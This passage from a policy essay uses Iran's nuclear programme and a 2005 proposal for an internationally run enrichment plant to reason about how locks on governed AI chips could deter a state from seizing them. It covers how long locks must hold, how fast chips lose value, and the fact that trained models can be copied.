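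Iran was caught hiding one plant and then hid another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure alone deters, and it fits what the pessimists expect when an open plant is under inspection and vulnerable to attack. But both plants were discovered before Iran had made a weapon with them, and discovery led to years of negotiation and sanctions, which hiding a plant was supposed to avoid.

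In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with six powers and the European Union. Narang considers it one of the few agreements that moved a state from hiding back to hedging. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and Shaw adds that it reinforced divisions among Iran's leaders over whether to build one. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while the IAEA was still certifying that Iran complied. Writing about sanctions policy, Miller (2019) argued that a state that accepts a bargain has to receive prompt and meaningful relief. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and the same would be true of a state if keyholders withheld its licences while it was keeping the rules.

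After the American withdrawal, Iran enriched more uranium, and to higher levels. By 2024 the IAEA estimated that Iran held more than 142 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, though Iranian obstruction kept inspectors from verifying the total stock. Iran was shortening the time it would need to build a bomb, mostly in the open, but it stopped short of building one. Fear of attack may have stopped it, or its leaders may not have agreed that they wanted to go further, and outside observers cannot distinguish between the two.

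Any deterrence that existed did not prevent a war. On 12 and 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases, scientists and military personnel, and the United States then joined the attacks. The White House said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. American and Israeli intelligence assessments were more cautious, and more than a month later the extent of the damage was still unclear, according to *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025) by RUSI, a British defence institute. RUSI judged that the attacks had set back Iran's ability to build a weapon but had not removed it.

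Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) expected many in Tehran to call for a redoubled effort, since the attacks had exposed the weakness of Iran's conventional forces. Braut-Hegghammer's argument would predict this for an advanced state, but a forecast of a debate among Iran's leaders does not show that they decided to build a bomb. A second and larger war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Iran's choices since then are poor evidence of how a government behaves when it merely expects a slow and visible route, because Iran had been attacked twice within nine months.

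Iran's earlier record is more useful on timing. Almost 23 years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the strikes of June 2025. In that time other governments tried talks, sanctions and sabotage, and their patience depended on believing that Iran still needed time to make a bomb. The running example uses a steady monthly rate of intervention, but governments may do little for years and then act all at once when they think time is running out.

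### An enrichment plant built with seizure in mind

One proposal for Iran closely resembled governed compute. In 2005 Sir John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a former analyst for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, drew up a plan for an internationally owned enrichment plant in Iran. They outlined it the following year in *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward. Iran would lease its equipment to a partnership with Britain, France and Germany, and promise not to enrich uranium in any other way. Foreigners would hold the key management posts and form a majority on every shift.

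The partnership would also bring in much better centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) from Urenco, a European company. Only Urenco's staff would handle the sensitive parts, inside closed "black boxes". Urenco's plant in the United States is a partial precedent, which the Washington Institute cites as an example of a facility that a foreign company controls and operates.

Thomson and Forden planned for the possibility that Iran would seize the plant. Self-destruct mechanisms in the Urenco machines were to "deter and spoil expropriation", so they would be useful both before a seizure and during one. Thomson and Forden also relied, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had in 1946, on a seizure revealing a state's intentions before it had weapons. Iran would have to take the property of powerful governments and signal that it intended to build nuclear weapons, and it would remain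 vulnerable until it had built and tested them. They concluded that expropriation was feasible but not likely.

Their plan also limited what a host could gain by seizing the plant. The Urenco machines would arrive in batches over seven years or more, up to a total of about 50,000. Until the first batch was running, the plant would use Iran's own inefficient machines, which they estimated could not make enough material for a weapon in that time. A host that seized the plant early would get little and would not receive the remaining machines.

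A supplier of governed chips could copy this. In the running example, the lock has to hold for eight and a half months to deter the state once all the chips, worth 100, have been delivered. When half have arrived, worth 50, about five months is enough. When only a tenth have arrived, almost any delay is enough, because the state would already lose as much from exposure as the chips are worth. This protection weakens as deliveries continue, so the last batches would need the strongest locks.

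Critics' main objections to the plan were that Iran could use the plant as cover for secret work or could expropriate it. Thomson replied in a 2008 open letter that international staff moving around the site would make both harder, and that Iran would have trouble copying machines it could not look inside. Foreign staff would indeed make it harder to divert people and equipment to a hidden plant. They would be less likely to notice one that used different people, although the proposal also gave IAEA inspectors extra rights to look elsewhere in the country.

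Thomson and Forden expected the penalties for expropriation or a clandestine programme to be "both high and virtually certain". That seems too confident, given the Security Council's uneven record with Iraq and Iklé's warnings about what follows detection. They also conceded that if Iran's leaders were determined to have nuclear weapons, they would do better not to agree to the scheme. If only well-intentioned governments join an agreement, there may never be a seizure, and that record would show very little about whether the agreement's locks deter one.

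The parties never built the plant, so there is no case of a host deciding whether to seize one.

### How chips differ from uranium

A state loses less by waiting for a bomb than by waiting to unlock chips. A weapon finished in 1995 would have frightened Iraq's neighbours about as much as one finished in 1985, and enriched uranium does not go out of date. In the running example, chips lose 3 per cent of their value a month, so after ten years they are worth less than 3 per cent of the original. A delay that Saddam could tolerate would make most chip seizures pointless, so the nuclear record may understate how much delay deters them. The difference shrinks if an agreement has halted the race.

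A trained AI model is harder to destroy than a reactor because it can be copied. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor shortly before it was due to run, and Syria lost everything it had hoped to get from it. If a state gets its seized chips running and trains a powerful AI model on them, it can copy the model to other sites, and bombing the data centre afterwards will not remove those copies. To keep the state from getting the model, responders would have to act before training finished. After that, they could still limit how many copies the state could run, since running them also takes chips.

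The states in Narang's study also had to build almost everything they needed. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to construct, and other states caught Iran and Syria while they were still building. Governed chips, by contrast, are already running in data centres, and a state that wants to hide chips can buy them finished. The nine-in-ten failure rate of secret bomb programmes may therefore overstate how often secret AI projects would fail, although large data centres are hard to conceal for other reasons.

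Because the chips are already built, outsiders also have less to watch. They can photograph a reactor from above and judge roughly how much work remains. But engineers trying to defeat a lock may make no visible progress for months, then find a flaw that lets them unlock every chip within a week. A government that waited until the last safe moment to act, as Israel seems to have done in Syria, could not reliably tell when that moment was.
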